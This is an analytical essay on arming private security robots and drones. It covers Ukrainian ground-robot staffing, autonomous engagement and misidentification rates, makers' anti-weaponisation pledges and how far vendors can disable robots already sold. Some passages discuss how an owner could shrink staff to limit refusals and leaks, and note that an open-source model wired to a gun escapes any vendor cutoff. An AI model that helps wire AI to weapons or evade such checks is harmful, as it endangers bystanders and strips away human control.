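In 2014, the South African company Desert Wolf offered mines a drone called the Skunk for use against crowds. It had eight rotors and four paintball guns that could fire pepper balls, dye markers or solid plastic balls. The company advertised that the drone could fire up to 80 balls a second and carry 4,000, enough for 50 seconds of continuous fire at that rate. Like Mithril's drones, the Skunk also had strobe lights and loudspeakers.

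Hennie Kieser, Desert Wolf's managing director, told the BBC that June that an international mining company had ordered 25 Skunks at about $46,000 each, but he would not name the customer. The order may have been real, though his statement is the only evidence for it. Neither Desert Wolf nor any mining company appears to have confirmed a delivery since, and there is no clear record of anyone using a Skunk on strikers.

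Kieser defended the Skunk by citing the Marikana massacre of August 2012, when South African police shot dead 34 striking workers at a platinum mine. He thought everyone would be safer if drones with non-lethal weapons replaced police on foot. The argument is serious because a drone operator is in no danger. The International Trade Union Confederation called the drone repugnant and wanted governments to stop companies from using such technology on workers.

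The union confederation had the better case, at least for drones that the mine controls. Most strikers threaten nobody, and many are striking legally. A pilot at a school tries to hit one man, whereas a gun that fires dozens of balls a second into a crowd will also hit people who have done nothing and perhaps can't get out of the way. The mine's owner also makes money if the strike ends, and a strike can last for weeks, so he has a motive to use the drones and many chances to do so.

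Staff could still restrain him by refusing to fly the drones. The Skunk needed operators, and a local guard might have relatives in the crowd, though an operator in another country probably wouldn't. Mithril's staff would have good reason to refuse, since the Boerne draft limits the drones to life-threatening emergencies. But a mine that bought its drones outright and hired its own pilots could write its own rules.

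### Trespassers

PaintCam, a home security camera that fires paintballs, needs no pilot. A Slovenian company, OZ-IT, announced it in April 2024 and planned to crowdfund it on Kickstarter. According to the publicity, the camera recognises faces, warns strangers to leave, and fires paintballs or tear gas at those who stay. In doubtful cases, the owner could give instructions by phone or let the camera act on its own.

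If PaintCam fires without the owner's approval, it is engaging targets autonomously, which neither Axon nor Mithril has proposed for its drones. Of these products, PaintCam also comes closest to letting a private buyer use force without staff. But it is unclear how much money the company raised, and there is no good public evidence that customers received working cameras. The promotional videos don't show how often the camera would hit the right person.

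A paintball turret on a wall is much simpler than a drone that chases gunmen through a school, and a US ban on armed drones would not cover it. Its paintballs can still blind people who aren't wearing goggles, and deciding whom to shoot is harder than it is with the drone. The drone's operators can see that a man firing a rifle in a corridor is a threat, but it is usually unclear whether a trespasser in a garden is one. A stranger who bangs on the door at night and won't leave might be warning the occupants that the house is on fire, and face recognition can establish only that he isn't on the owner's list.

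## How many people an armed robot force still needs

A camera like PaintCam guards one garden, but the owner of a mine or a large estate might want 50 armed robots on duty at all hours. The number of people he needed would depend on which jobs the robots could do alone. People might have to supervise the robots, approve each use of force, keep them repaired, charged and loaded, and arrest trespassers or hold ground.

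The best evidence on these jobs comes from Ukraine, whose army is short of soldiers and so has a strong reason to automate. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the army's ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026. Most of the robots deliver supplies or fetch the wounded, and in one leading brigade only 2% of their tasks are combat. They have to cross shell craters while drones attack them, so each probably needs more people than a robot guarding a fence in peacetime would.

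### Supervising the robots

Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time staff. If N robots are on duty and each operator can handle k of them, the owner needs about 4.2 × N / k operators, with N / k rounded up to a whole number. For 50 robots, that is 210 operators if each handles one robot, 42 if each handles five, and about 13 if each handles 20.

In Ukraine, k is close to one. Bidochko reports that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and cites an estimate by the chief executive of Ark Robotics that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. That is one executive's guess, but it fits what the war correspondent Korshak saw when he visited a ground-robot battalion around the end of 2025. In his *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots* (UGVs are unmanned ground vehicles), every robot has a human operator, and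 a control team helps the operator interpret the screens.

The ratio of robots to people can be even lower. The SGR-A1, a South Korean gun turret made by Samsung, reportedly needed at least two people per machine, an operator and a commander, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). At that ratio, staffing 50 turrets around the clock would take 420 people, even though turrets don't need drivers. But the SGR-A1 dates from 2006 and the army has retired it, so a modern version might need fewer people.

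Robot operators in Ukraine spend much of their time driving. The robots typically travel at up to 15 km an hour, and a single mission can require hours of uninterrupted control. In March 2026, a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 km away.

Supervising robots is much easier on a private site. Patrol robots already follow their routes alone, so one operator could probably watch five, and perhaps 20 on a quiet night. Both figures are assumptions, because neither armies nor manufacturers appear to have published a measured value of k well above one for armed ground robots.

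For now, remote control reduces the danger to personnel more than it reduces the number needed. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs, but the operator survives if the enemy destroys the robot. This protection matters much less to a warehouse owner, whose guards are rarely shot at, than to an army under fire.

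Some Ukrainian units claim much bigger savings. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit that attacks with ground robots, said in an interview that destroying a dugout and the soldiers in it would take up to eight people, and that his unit sent two exploding robots instead (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). By his count, the unit has replaced 6,000 people on such missions. The unit reports just over 400 strikes, which would have taken about 3,200 people at eight per strike, so either many operations would have needed far larger teams or his count is too high. His count also leaves out everyone who drives and repairs the robots.

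### Approving each use of force

When a human must authorise fire, software like SENTRY's carries out most of the steps before a shot. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added AI that helps operators detect enemy soldiers at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

An operator who only has to approve shots can cover many robots if alerts come one at a time. If ten people climb the fence at once in different places and the only operator on duty spends 30 seconds on each, the last decision comes five minutes after the alarm. Someone walking at normal speed will have gone about 400 metres by then. The owner could keep ten operators on duty, which takes 42 staff, or let the robots fire without approval.

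This is why autonomous engagement could remove most of the remaining operators. Automated driving eliminates more operators at first, since it raises k from one to five or more, but an owner who expects crowds or raids must still pay operators who have nothing to do on most nights. Autonomous engagement would also remove the people who look at a trespasser and decide whether he deserves to be hurt.

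Some buyers have turned down the option of letting a robot fire on its own. The Super aEgis II is a gun turret that the South Korean company DODAAM finished developing in 2010. It carries a heavy machine gun and can supposedly detect a person 3 km away in daylight. DODAAM originally designed it to detect people, warn them aloud and fire without human help. According to SIPRI, prospective users worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards.

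DODAAM responded by giving the turret three modes. In the first, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. In the second, the turret can fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, it runs with nobody supervising it in real time. DODAAM said all its users had chosen the first mode.

The only buyers that SIPRI names are Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which reportedly used the turret to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure. SIPRI bases its account of the buyers and their worries on a 2015 BBC article by Simon Parkin, and the claim about their settings comes from the maker. These sources are decent evidence that the first customers wanted a person in control, but weak evidence of how they use the turret now. There seems to be no record of a private buyer.

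The customers may have been worried about embarrassment or shooting their own troops rather than about harming intruders. A company that expects a lawsuit has similar reasons to be careful, but a bunker owner who expects the courts to be gone has fewer. The safeguard is also optional, because the turret has other modes in which it can fire without approval.

### How often the machine would be wrong

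Nobody appears to have published how often a sentry gun mistakes a bystander for an intruder. According to SIPRI, such guns recognise people chiefly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, and DODAAM was reportedly working on software that would tell friend from foe by uniform. Neither feature would help much to tell a burglar from a cleaner in a car park, since both wear ordinary clothes.

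Even a low error rate would be a serious problem on a private site, because intruders are rare. Suppose 200 people with a right to be there pass the robots each night, one intruder comes each month, and the software judges 99% of people correctly. Over 30 nights, it would wrongly identify about 60 people as intruders and would probably catch the real one. If it were right 99.9% of the time, it would still wrongly identify six people for every real intruder. The owner could give staff electronic badges, but a firefighter or a lost child wouldn't have one.

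An owner could avoid most of these errors by letting robots fire only where nobody should ever be, such as the gap between two fences. Some lawyers similarly argue that a fully autonomous turret could be lawful in war in an area where it is reasonable to expect no civilians. This rule would suit a few private places, but the owner would still need guards to deal with the public.

Ukraine's army has more reason than most to let robots kill without human approval, but officially it won't. A Ukrainian official quoted in Small Wars Journal said that children and elderly people still live where the robots fight, and that letting robots decide to kill "would be a very dangerous development". Troops at the front may not always follow this policy, but Korshak asked about autonomy and was told that the robots need a human operator, "full stop".

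Individuals have also experimented with AI-controlled guns. In 2025, OpenAI cut off a developer who had linked its model to a motorised rifle. In a widely shared video, he told the system aloud where an attack was coming from, and the rifle turned and fired at nearby walls, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*. The developer chose the directions and there was nobody to hit, so the video provides almost no evidence of whether the model could tell an intruder from a bystander.

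OpenAI forbids customers to use its products to develop or use weapons. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that OpenAI said it had identified the violation and told the developer to stop before a reporter asked about it. An AI company can therefore refuse to take part in a use of force, much as an employee can, but only if it finds out. This developer had posted a video. Gizmodo points out that many open-source models could do the same job. If a buyer ran one on his own computers, no company could cut him off.

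### Repairs, batteries and ammunition

The battalion that Korshak visited had "dozens" of ground robots. He guessed that 200 to 250 people worked there to drive, repair, power and protect them. Kyiv Post reported that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot unit, probably the same battalion, had several dozen robots. If that means 36 to 60, the unit had roughly three to seven people per robot.

Korshak compared sending out a robot to launching a fighter jet. Besides the operator, it took intelligence staff, a maintenance worker, someone to haul the robot towards the front on a trailer, a team to protect the trailer, and a commander to coordinate everything. The battalion's commander had more robots than people to operate them. He could probably run most of them for a short surge but couldn't keep them all working constantly, and he saw no quick solution except machines that need fewer people.

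A private owner could do without the intelligence staff and, in normal times, the team guarding the trailer, but he would still need technicians. Ukraine's army recruits them separately from operators. A Ukrainian Ministry of Defence job advertisement, *Master Technician, UGV Repair*, lists diagnosing faults, repairing the robots, checking their electronics and preparing them for missions. None of the Ukrainian accounts describes one robot repairing another.

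Many robots need work before they can be used. Ukrainian units modify nearly every model they receive, often adding their own cameras and satellite terminals, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. Soldiers estimated that the army uses about 200 models, and spare parts are hard to get. One manufacturer replaces wheels at its own expense so that units can get a robot repaired in a week instead of a month.

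Much of this trouble comes from buying so many models so quickly. Ukraine's 93rd Brigade now limits itself to ten models it trusts, and a private owner could choose just one. His technicians would have less to learn and fewer parts to stock. But a battalion commander warned that a unit that relies on one or two makers is in trouble if their parts stop arriving.

Charging is the easiest of these jobs to automate. Asylon's DroneDog already walks back to its shelter to recharge, whereas Ukrainian crews generally charge their robots overnight and may haul them by trailer to a place with power. But an owner has to buy and repair extra robots to cover for the ones that are charging. If each robot can work 12 hours a day, the owner needs 100 to keep 50 on duty around the clock.

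Reloading still depends on people. In 2025, Zinkevych's soldiers reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with only one robot and its machine gun stationed there. The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. A guard robot would fire far less often, so reloading it would take little time, but someone would still have to check the weapon regularly because pepper gel can leak away.

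People also have to recover robots that break down. When a Ukrainian robot gets stuck in mud or its battery dies, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to retrieve it, as Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes. On an estate, someone would only have to walk a short distance with a trolley, though this would be more dangerous if the robot had broken down among rioters.

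### Arresting people and holding ground

Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that an operation in July 2025 using only drones and ground robots led Russian soldiers to surrender, with no Ukrainian casualties, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield*. The machines coerced people without a soldier beside them, but human operators were controlling the machines.

Such a surrender would be harder to repeat on private land. A soldier in a trench has good reason to think that the robot will kill him if he doesn't surrender. A trespasser may doubt that a warehouse owner would dare to shoot him, and so leave or carry on. If he does give up, a person still has to search him and keep him there until the police come, because a robot dog has no hands to do it.

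Robots also struggle to hold ground against a capable opponent. According to the Atlantic Council, when small groups of Russian soldiers slip into a town, Ukraine needs soldiers to clear and hold the buildings. Late in 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated the attack (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

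In late 2025, a robot maker said one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day, Bidochko reports. At that rate, an owner with 100 robots would run out in 20 to 50 days. Korshak was told that one battalion lost less than one robot a week, so losses depend heavily on where units send them. Near Kupiansk, robots that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four, according to Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026). An ordinary burglar has no attack drones, but a gang might have them in the sort of collapse that Rushkoff's investors feared.

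### What humanoids have shown

Humanoid robots might eventually make arrests because they have arms and hands. In October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree unveiled the H2-X "Guardian", which it presents as a bodyguard. In its promotional video, the robot kicks, somersaults, lifts the front of a car and scares off an actor holding a knife. It is based on Unitree's H2, which is 71 inches tall and weighs about 155 pounds, according to Landymore (2026), in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*.

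Although the video is good evidence that the robot is strong and agile, it is poor evidence that the robot could work as a guard, because Unitree did not say whether it was acting autonomously, following a programmed routine or obeying an operator. If an operator controlled every move, the robot would take over the guard's physical work, but the force would still need about as many people. The actor also ran away, so the robot never had to restrain anyone who was struggling. In another scene, the robot saves a child-sized dummy from a slow-moving car by knocking it hard onto the pavement, which could have given a real child brain damage.

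Unitree claims the H2-X can run for up to eight hours, compared with three for the standard H2, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) reports that the eight-hour figure is for standing, and that Unitree had not announced a price or sales plans. At eight hours per charge, an owner would need at least three charges or three robots to cover one post for a day, and more if the robots had to walk or fight.

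The San Francisco startup Foundation sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine for testing in February 2026, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026). The company's chief executive said in Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* that the tests included moving supplies and mapping the insides of buildings. RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) reported that the robots showed great potential but also serious technical limitations.

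Foundation's plans for the next version suggest what those limitations were. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* reports that the company is working on protection against water and dust, a battery that lasts about six hours, the ability to recover from falls, and better hands that could help the robot fire weapons. There is no sign that anyone has tested whether a Phantom can make arrests.

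Foundation has $24 million in US military research contracts and hopes to make at least 40,000 humanoid robots a year by the end of 2027. In the long term, it wants each one to cost under $20,000, about half of what an American guard earns in a year. If it came close to that and the robots could work alone, they would be much cheaper than guards, but buyers would still have to pay an operator for any robot that needed one.

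### Staffing a force of 50

The estimate below is for an owner who keeps 50 robots on duty at all hours. It assumes that he owns 100 robots to allow time for charging, and that one technician working ordinary hours can look after ten of them. It also assumes that four people are always on site to arrest trespassers and deal with emergencies, which takes about 17 staff. In the last column, the robots fire without approval, and one person at a time watches for faults.

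| Staff | 1 robot per operator | 5 robots per operator | 20 robots per operator | Autonomous engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 210 | 42 | 11 | 4 |
| Technicians | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Responders | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 237 | 69 | 38 | 31 |

The technician figure is a guess, since there seems to be no published ratio for repair crews. The figures also leave out managers and cover for holidays and sickness. The first total is close to the size of the battalion that Korshak visited, which slightly supports the estimate, but his headcount was also a guess and the battalion couldn't keep all its robots running.

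The second column shows an owner who needs ten operators on duty in case of a mass break-in. Autonomous engagement would cut his staff from 69 to 31. At the quiet site in the third column, it would cut only seven people from the staff, and the owner would take on all the risk of shooting the wrong person. In both cases, most of the remaining staff would be responders, so the next big reduction would require either a humanoid that could make arrests or an owner who didn't care about arrests.

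Real staffing can be far from such an estimate. Mithril's drones, for example, have a team of 11 or 12, which is a lot of people to confront one gunman, but the team can serve many schools because shootings are so rare. Several private owners could share operators in the same way. Each owner would pay for fewer people, but the operators would work for an outside company, and the owner could not choose them for their loyalty.

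### Refusal in a smaller force

Cutting staff makes leaks less likely, but even a large cut can leave the risk high. Suppose each employee has a 5% chance of reporting an illegal order, regardless of what the others do. A leak is then practically certain with 237 employees, about 80% likely with 31, and 19% likely with four. A real owner could lower these odds by hiring relatives or keeping technicians away from the video, but the odds would be higher if one person's decision to talk encouraged the others.

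Staff can't refuse an order to use force when the robots engage autonomously, because the owner gives nobody such an order. A technician who refills the pepper gel on Monday may learn only then that the robots sprayed someone on Saturday. He can still quit or go to the police, but it is too late to prevent the spraying. The few remaining staff therefore have less power to prevent the use of force than the guards they replaced.

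Technicians have much more power over the whole force than guards do. A guard who changes sides takes one gun with him, and the owner still has hundreds of other guards. A technician who can change the software on every robot might be able to switch them all off or hand control of them to somebody else. The owner could require two technicians to approve any change, but then either one could block it. With only ten technicians, he would also find it hard to replace a few who left together.

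When an armed robot force needs fewer people, fewer can refuse an individual order, but each person who defects is more dangerous. This suits an owner who wants to hurt trespassers whom guards would leave alone much better than it suits Rushkoff's bunker owner, who mainly feared that his guards would take over.

Higher pay could reduce the danger. At $40,000 each, 237 employees cost about $9.5 million a year. The same payroll divided among 31 people comes to about $306,000 each, which would give them a strong interest in staying loyal. But money would not help the bunker owner after a collapse, when he would depend on a handful of people who knew how to control his robots.

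## Makers' pledges and their hold over robots already sold

An owner with a few loyal technicians would still depend on the robots' maker for software and parts, and the maker may be able to switch the robots off. Some makers have also promised not to help anyone arm their robots, so a private buyer who wanted to arm them would have to bypass the maker or choose one that doesn't check.

### The open letter of October 2022

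In October 2022, six companies published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". Boston Dynamics led the effort, and Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree joined it. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed the full text.

The companies pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that makes such robots possible, and not to support anyone else who does. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. These last two promises are weak, because a company can review very few plans and say that more wasn't possible, and it can explore a safety feature for years without building one.

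The letter blames a small number of people who had publicized makeshift efforts to arm robots that anyone could buy. It doesn't name them, but that year the robot dog at the Russian arms fair had carried a rocket launcher, and Alexander Atamanov had shown one with a submachine gun. Both machines looked like Unitree's, so Unitree had good reason to distance itself from them.

The letter doesn't define "general-purpose". The term arguably excludes robots designed as weapons from the start, such as Skyborne's CODiAQ, and gun turrets on walls. The promise about software covers some of these cases, since a signatory would probably break it by putting its walking software into a purpose-built weapon.

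The letter makes an exception for governments but not for private buyers. Its signatories wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use for defence and law enforcement. It is unclear whether this covers only the weapons that states had in 2022 or also new ones of the same kind. In a statement issued with the letter, Boston Dynamics (2022) said it would keep working with police and military agencies that protect the public, on tasks such as inspecting unexploded bombs.

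Nobody enforces the letter, which sets no penalty and creates no body to investigate complaints. The signatories acknowledged that their commitment was not enough by itself and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse. Some later backed state bills.

### Ghost Robotics

Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog carried the SPUR rifle, did not sign. It doesn't appear to have replied to the letter, but its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, had already told TechCrunch, "We're not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the ..." according to an article reposted on cur.at. Ghost limited its buyers instead, selling only to the US and allied governments.

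This position has some merit, because an elected government is accountable to voters for how its army uses robots, while a robot company is accountable mainly to its shareholders. Parikh also said that Ghost didn't know what the military did with its machines. That defence is weaker, since Ghost had shown an armed one at a trade convention.

Neither policy helps a private buyer who wants an armed robot. Ghost allowed weapons on its robots but wouldn't sell to private buyers, and Boston Dynamics forbids weapons on the robots it sells them. Such a buyer would have the best chance with a maker that sells to anyone and rarely checks how its robots are used.

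### Screening buyers

A maker has the most power before the sale, because it can refuse to sell. Boston Dynamics says it talks to prospective customers about how they intend to use its robots. Vice's *Boston Dynamics* reported in 2021 that the company also checks orders against the US government's denied persons list, which names people barred from receiving American exports and so would not flag a rich buyer with a clean record.

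The clearest documented refusal was of a haunted house's order for Spot. Michael Perry, then a vice-president at Boston Dynamics, said he had turned down the "pretty lucrative" order because the customer wanted the robot to jump out at visitors, according to Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*. This is decent evidence that the company sometimes gives up revenue to keep its rules. But the haunted house had disclosed its plans, and a buyer who wanted to arm a robot could lie about its purpose, for example by saying he needed it to inspect pipes.

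Makers can also afford screening much more easily when the robot is expensive. Suppose questioning a customer and checking the answers costs $500 in staff time. That is less than 1% of the price of a $75,000 Spot but nearly a third of the $1,600 price that *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) gives for Unitree's Go2.

### What the contract lets Boston Dynamics do

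After the sale, the maker has to rely on its contract. The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) forbids customers from deliberately using the robot as a weapon, in support of a weapon, or to harm or "intimidate" people or animals. A customer who does any of this loses the warranty and the software licence, and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions.

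The customer also takes on more financial risk. The terms normally limit how much either side can claim from the other, but those limits don't apply to a customer who breaks the rule on weapons. If an armed Spot hurt a trespasser and he sued Boston Dynamics, the owner would generally have to cover the company's costs.

The word "intimidate" could cause trouble even for an owner with no weapons. Asylon's customers hope that a patrolling Spot will deter thieves, and Boston Dynamics evidently accepts that. Using a robot to film people and flash its lights is probably within the rules, but using one to chase strikers away from a gate might not be. It would be odd for the company to allow that if it objects to frightening people who have paid to be frightened.

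Leasing gives the maker more control than selling. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the company still owns the robot and can inspect it with ten days' notice. Only the company or a firm it has approved may repair it. Credible information that a customer *intends* to break an important term is enough to put the customer in default. The company may then repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process", though physically retrieving it could be difficult if it was armed and behind a fence.

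Asylon's analysts watch the video from the patrols it hires out, so they could see if a customer attached a gun to a robot. If Asylon ignored this, it would risk losing its own supply of robots from the maker.

Open Robotics, at the other extreme, has almost no hold over the users of ROS, the free set of software tools it develops for building robots. In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the organisation acknowledges that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its technology out of weapons, and promises only that its own people won't help.

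### Can the maker switch a robot off?

Boston Dynamics can probably disable a robot eventually, but there is no good evidence that it can do so during an attack. In 2020, Perry said the company could refuse to repair a misused robot and decline to renew its licence, which would in time deactivate the robot, according to an Associated Press article in the Daily Herald. A year later he told Digital Trends that the company couldn't "flip a switch" from its offices but could revoke the licence. He said this would cut the robot off from the company's server, and the robot then "won't be active anymore".

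The current terms give the company a legal right to disable a robot but don't specify how or how quickly it would do so. The company would also have to find out about the misuse. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, a Spot automatically sends performance data to the company whenever it is online, unless the user turns this off. It sends the more detailed service logs only with the user's permission. The company might therefore see no sign of misuse if a robot works alone on a private estate.

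The best-known test came in February 2021, before the letter. MSCHF, an art collective in Brooklyn, bought a Spot, mounted a paintball gun on its back and let people take turns driving it around a gallery over the internet. Boston Dynamics knew about the plan in advance and had suggested that Spot paint pictures instead. When MSCHF went ahead, the company condemned the project on Twitter and said it was considering its legal options. Perry said it was "unclear" whether a paintball gun broke the terms.

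The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog* reports that the event ended with Spot malfunctioning. MSCHF had half expected Boston Dynamics to shut the robot down and thought this would be good publicity, but there seems to be no evidence that the company did so. There also appears to be no public record of Boston Dynamics disabling or repossessing a Spot because someone had armed it. It may not have needed to, since few people have tried to arm a $75,000 robot in public.

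Refusing repairs may be the more reliable penalty. The legs of Asylon's robot dogs cracked on patrol until Boston Dynamics redesigned them, and an owner who could not replace broken legs would lose his robots one by one. He could buy spares in advance, but a large order might make the company suspicious.

### Unitree's robots with Chinese troops

Unitree's conduct is the hardest test of the letter so far. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robot dogs beside soldiers and armed drones in a joint exercise with Cambodia. In April 2025, the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot dog with a rifle on its back hits a target. A close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2. That July, a college in Chongqing showed two more Unitree robots at a military training exercise, one armed with a rifle and the other with a rocket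 launcher.

These examples come from a 2025 investigation by Kharon, a company that researches security risks in business. The robot dogs appeared in videos from China's military and state media, but a popular video of Unitree humanoids at a shooting drill was made with AI, according to DW.

Unitree replied in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, an article from War on the Rocks, accepts that Unitree "isn't really lying" but argues that the Communist Party brought the military to Unitree through channels that didn't require an order, a secret contract or the company's consent.

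The claim that others attached the weapons is plausible, because people can arm Unitree's robots without the company's help. US Marines fitted a rocket launcher to one for a test in 2023, presumably without Unitree's involvement.

But Unitree also promised to review its customers' plans when possible, and its sales to universities suggest that it did this badly or not at all. Kharon found that at least eight of its university customers held government or military licences for classified defence work. One of them, the North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree made the promise, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". A review that missed this customer would miss almost any other, though Unitree may have agreed to the sale before making the promise or sold through a dealer.

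Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, pointed out that Chinese rules from March 2025 limit what anyone can publish about the military, so the company might break the law by telling everything it knew. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese companies that it says support the military (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*).

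The Thermonator matters more to private buyers. Throwflame released this flamethrowing robot dog, which appears to be a Unitree Go2, 18 months after Unitree signed the letter. There seems to be no record of Unitree objecting, though it may have had no practical way to stop Throwflame from buying its robots. Throwflame, an American company, was still openly selling armed versions to the public, which the letter was meant to prevent.

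Unitree's prices make this a serious gap. An owner who wanted 100 robots, enough to keep 50 on duty, would pay $7.5 million for Spots and $160,000 for Go2s. The Go2 is much smaller and could not replace a Spot at most tasks, but it can carry a weapon. According to Martina, Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on research into four-legged movement that the US military had paid for, and a competitor that never signed the letter could build on the same research.

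### ICE buys Spot

In August 2026, the US immigration agency ICE announced that it planned to buy Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog. Cox (2026) found the plan in a public government database and reported it in *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots*. ICE wanted the robots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might be dangerous for its staff.

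ICE expected to spend $1 million to $2 million on Boston Dynamics robot dogs without inviting competing bids, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). That would pay for 13 to 26 robots at the usual $75,000 each, or fewer once accessories and support are included. The record listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance, with no reason given.

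*New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that by late September, ICE had a contract to use Spot to search hazardous places such as tunnels at the southwestern border. Police in Los Angeles and New York had already used the robot, and the Secret Service used Spots to help guard Donald Trump's Florida residence, Mar-a-Lago, in 2024, according to The Daily Wire's *ICE To Spend $2 Million On Strange New Kind Of K-9 Unit*.

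These plans do not break the letter. The robots are unarmed, and Boston Dynamics has always said Spot is for work like searching tunnels. Critics are more worried about what ICE might do later. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said that "the last thing ICE needs is a camera-equipped canine that can open doors".

Boston Dynamics said its terms prohibit any attempt to weaponize its robots. It also promises in its *Ethical Principles* to take "appropriate measures" if anyone uses its products for harm. The company did not answer when the Boston radio station WBUR asked what would happen if a customer broke these rules, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026).

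The contract requires American police customers to publish a policy on the robots' use before the first one arrives. The policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons. Private buyers have no such duty. They also don't have to announce their purchases in a public database, so a reporter would be much less likely to learn that one of them had ordered 20 robots.

Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thinks the maker's rules would be nearly worthless during an abuse. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, he imagines ICE agents using robot dogs to corral migrants. There would be no "vendor override", so the migrants would depend on the restraint of whoever held the controller, and afterwards on lawsuits and public pressure.

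He is probably right about a single incident. But a private owner who wanted to rely on armed robots every night for years would keep needing updates and new parts, which the maker could withhold after the first incident that reached the news. The maker might also find it easier to drop one rich customer than a federal agency. Its rules would therefore do little to protect the first trespasser who got hurt, but they might protect later ones.

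### Positions since 2025

None of the six signatories appears to have publicly withdrawn from the letter. Boston Dynamics kept the ban on weapons in its December 2025 terms and cited the letter again when reporters asked about ICE. ANYbotics reproduces the letter in full on its website, in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. Unitree has defended itself as a civilian company but has not said that the pledge no longer applies.

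Debate about the pledges has shifted towards military competition with China. Fiorillo (2026) told a House committee in June 2026 that advanced mobile robots are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses, and predicted that a robot able to cross complex terrain "will eventually be useful in the battlefield". This prediction is not a call to drop the pledge. But if American officials come to see armed robots as necessary, the signatories could lose military contracts to companies with no such rule. Foundation, which hopes its humanoids will fire weapons, is already competing for government work, and Cox notes that it recently pitched its robots to the department that runs ICE.

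A maker could start arming robots for the Pentagon and still refuse to arm them for anyone else, including private buyers, as Ghost's policy shows. However, it would then have a tested weapon mount and trained engineers, some of whom might leave to work for a private buyer.

### Depending on the maker

The maker's powers that could protect a trespasser also threaten the owner. If he replaces his guards with robots, a company he doesn't control can withdraw their software, and it could eventually stop all 50 robots by revoking a licence. He can't win the company over with a bonus or a private conversation, as he might a guard.

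The maker may also learn a lot about the owner's property. Boston Dynamics' sale terms let it use the data a Spot records, with no time limit, to solve support problems and improve its products. The company may also indefinitely keep technical data the customer provides, which can include images and the shape of the terrain. Its privacy notice limits access to support staff and some people who work on the product. These terms are normal for a robot that inspects factories, but an owner worried about leaks would have to consider that strangers at another company might know something about the property. A court could also order the company to hand over any data it holds.

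On an earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk said he worried that Tesla's shareholders might remove him after he had built an "enormous robot army". He wanted enough votes to have "a strong influence" over it, though not full control, and said he would not be comfortable building it without that influence. Two weeks later, the shareholders approved a pay plan that could raise his stake to about 25% if Tesla meets very ambitious targets.

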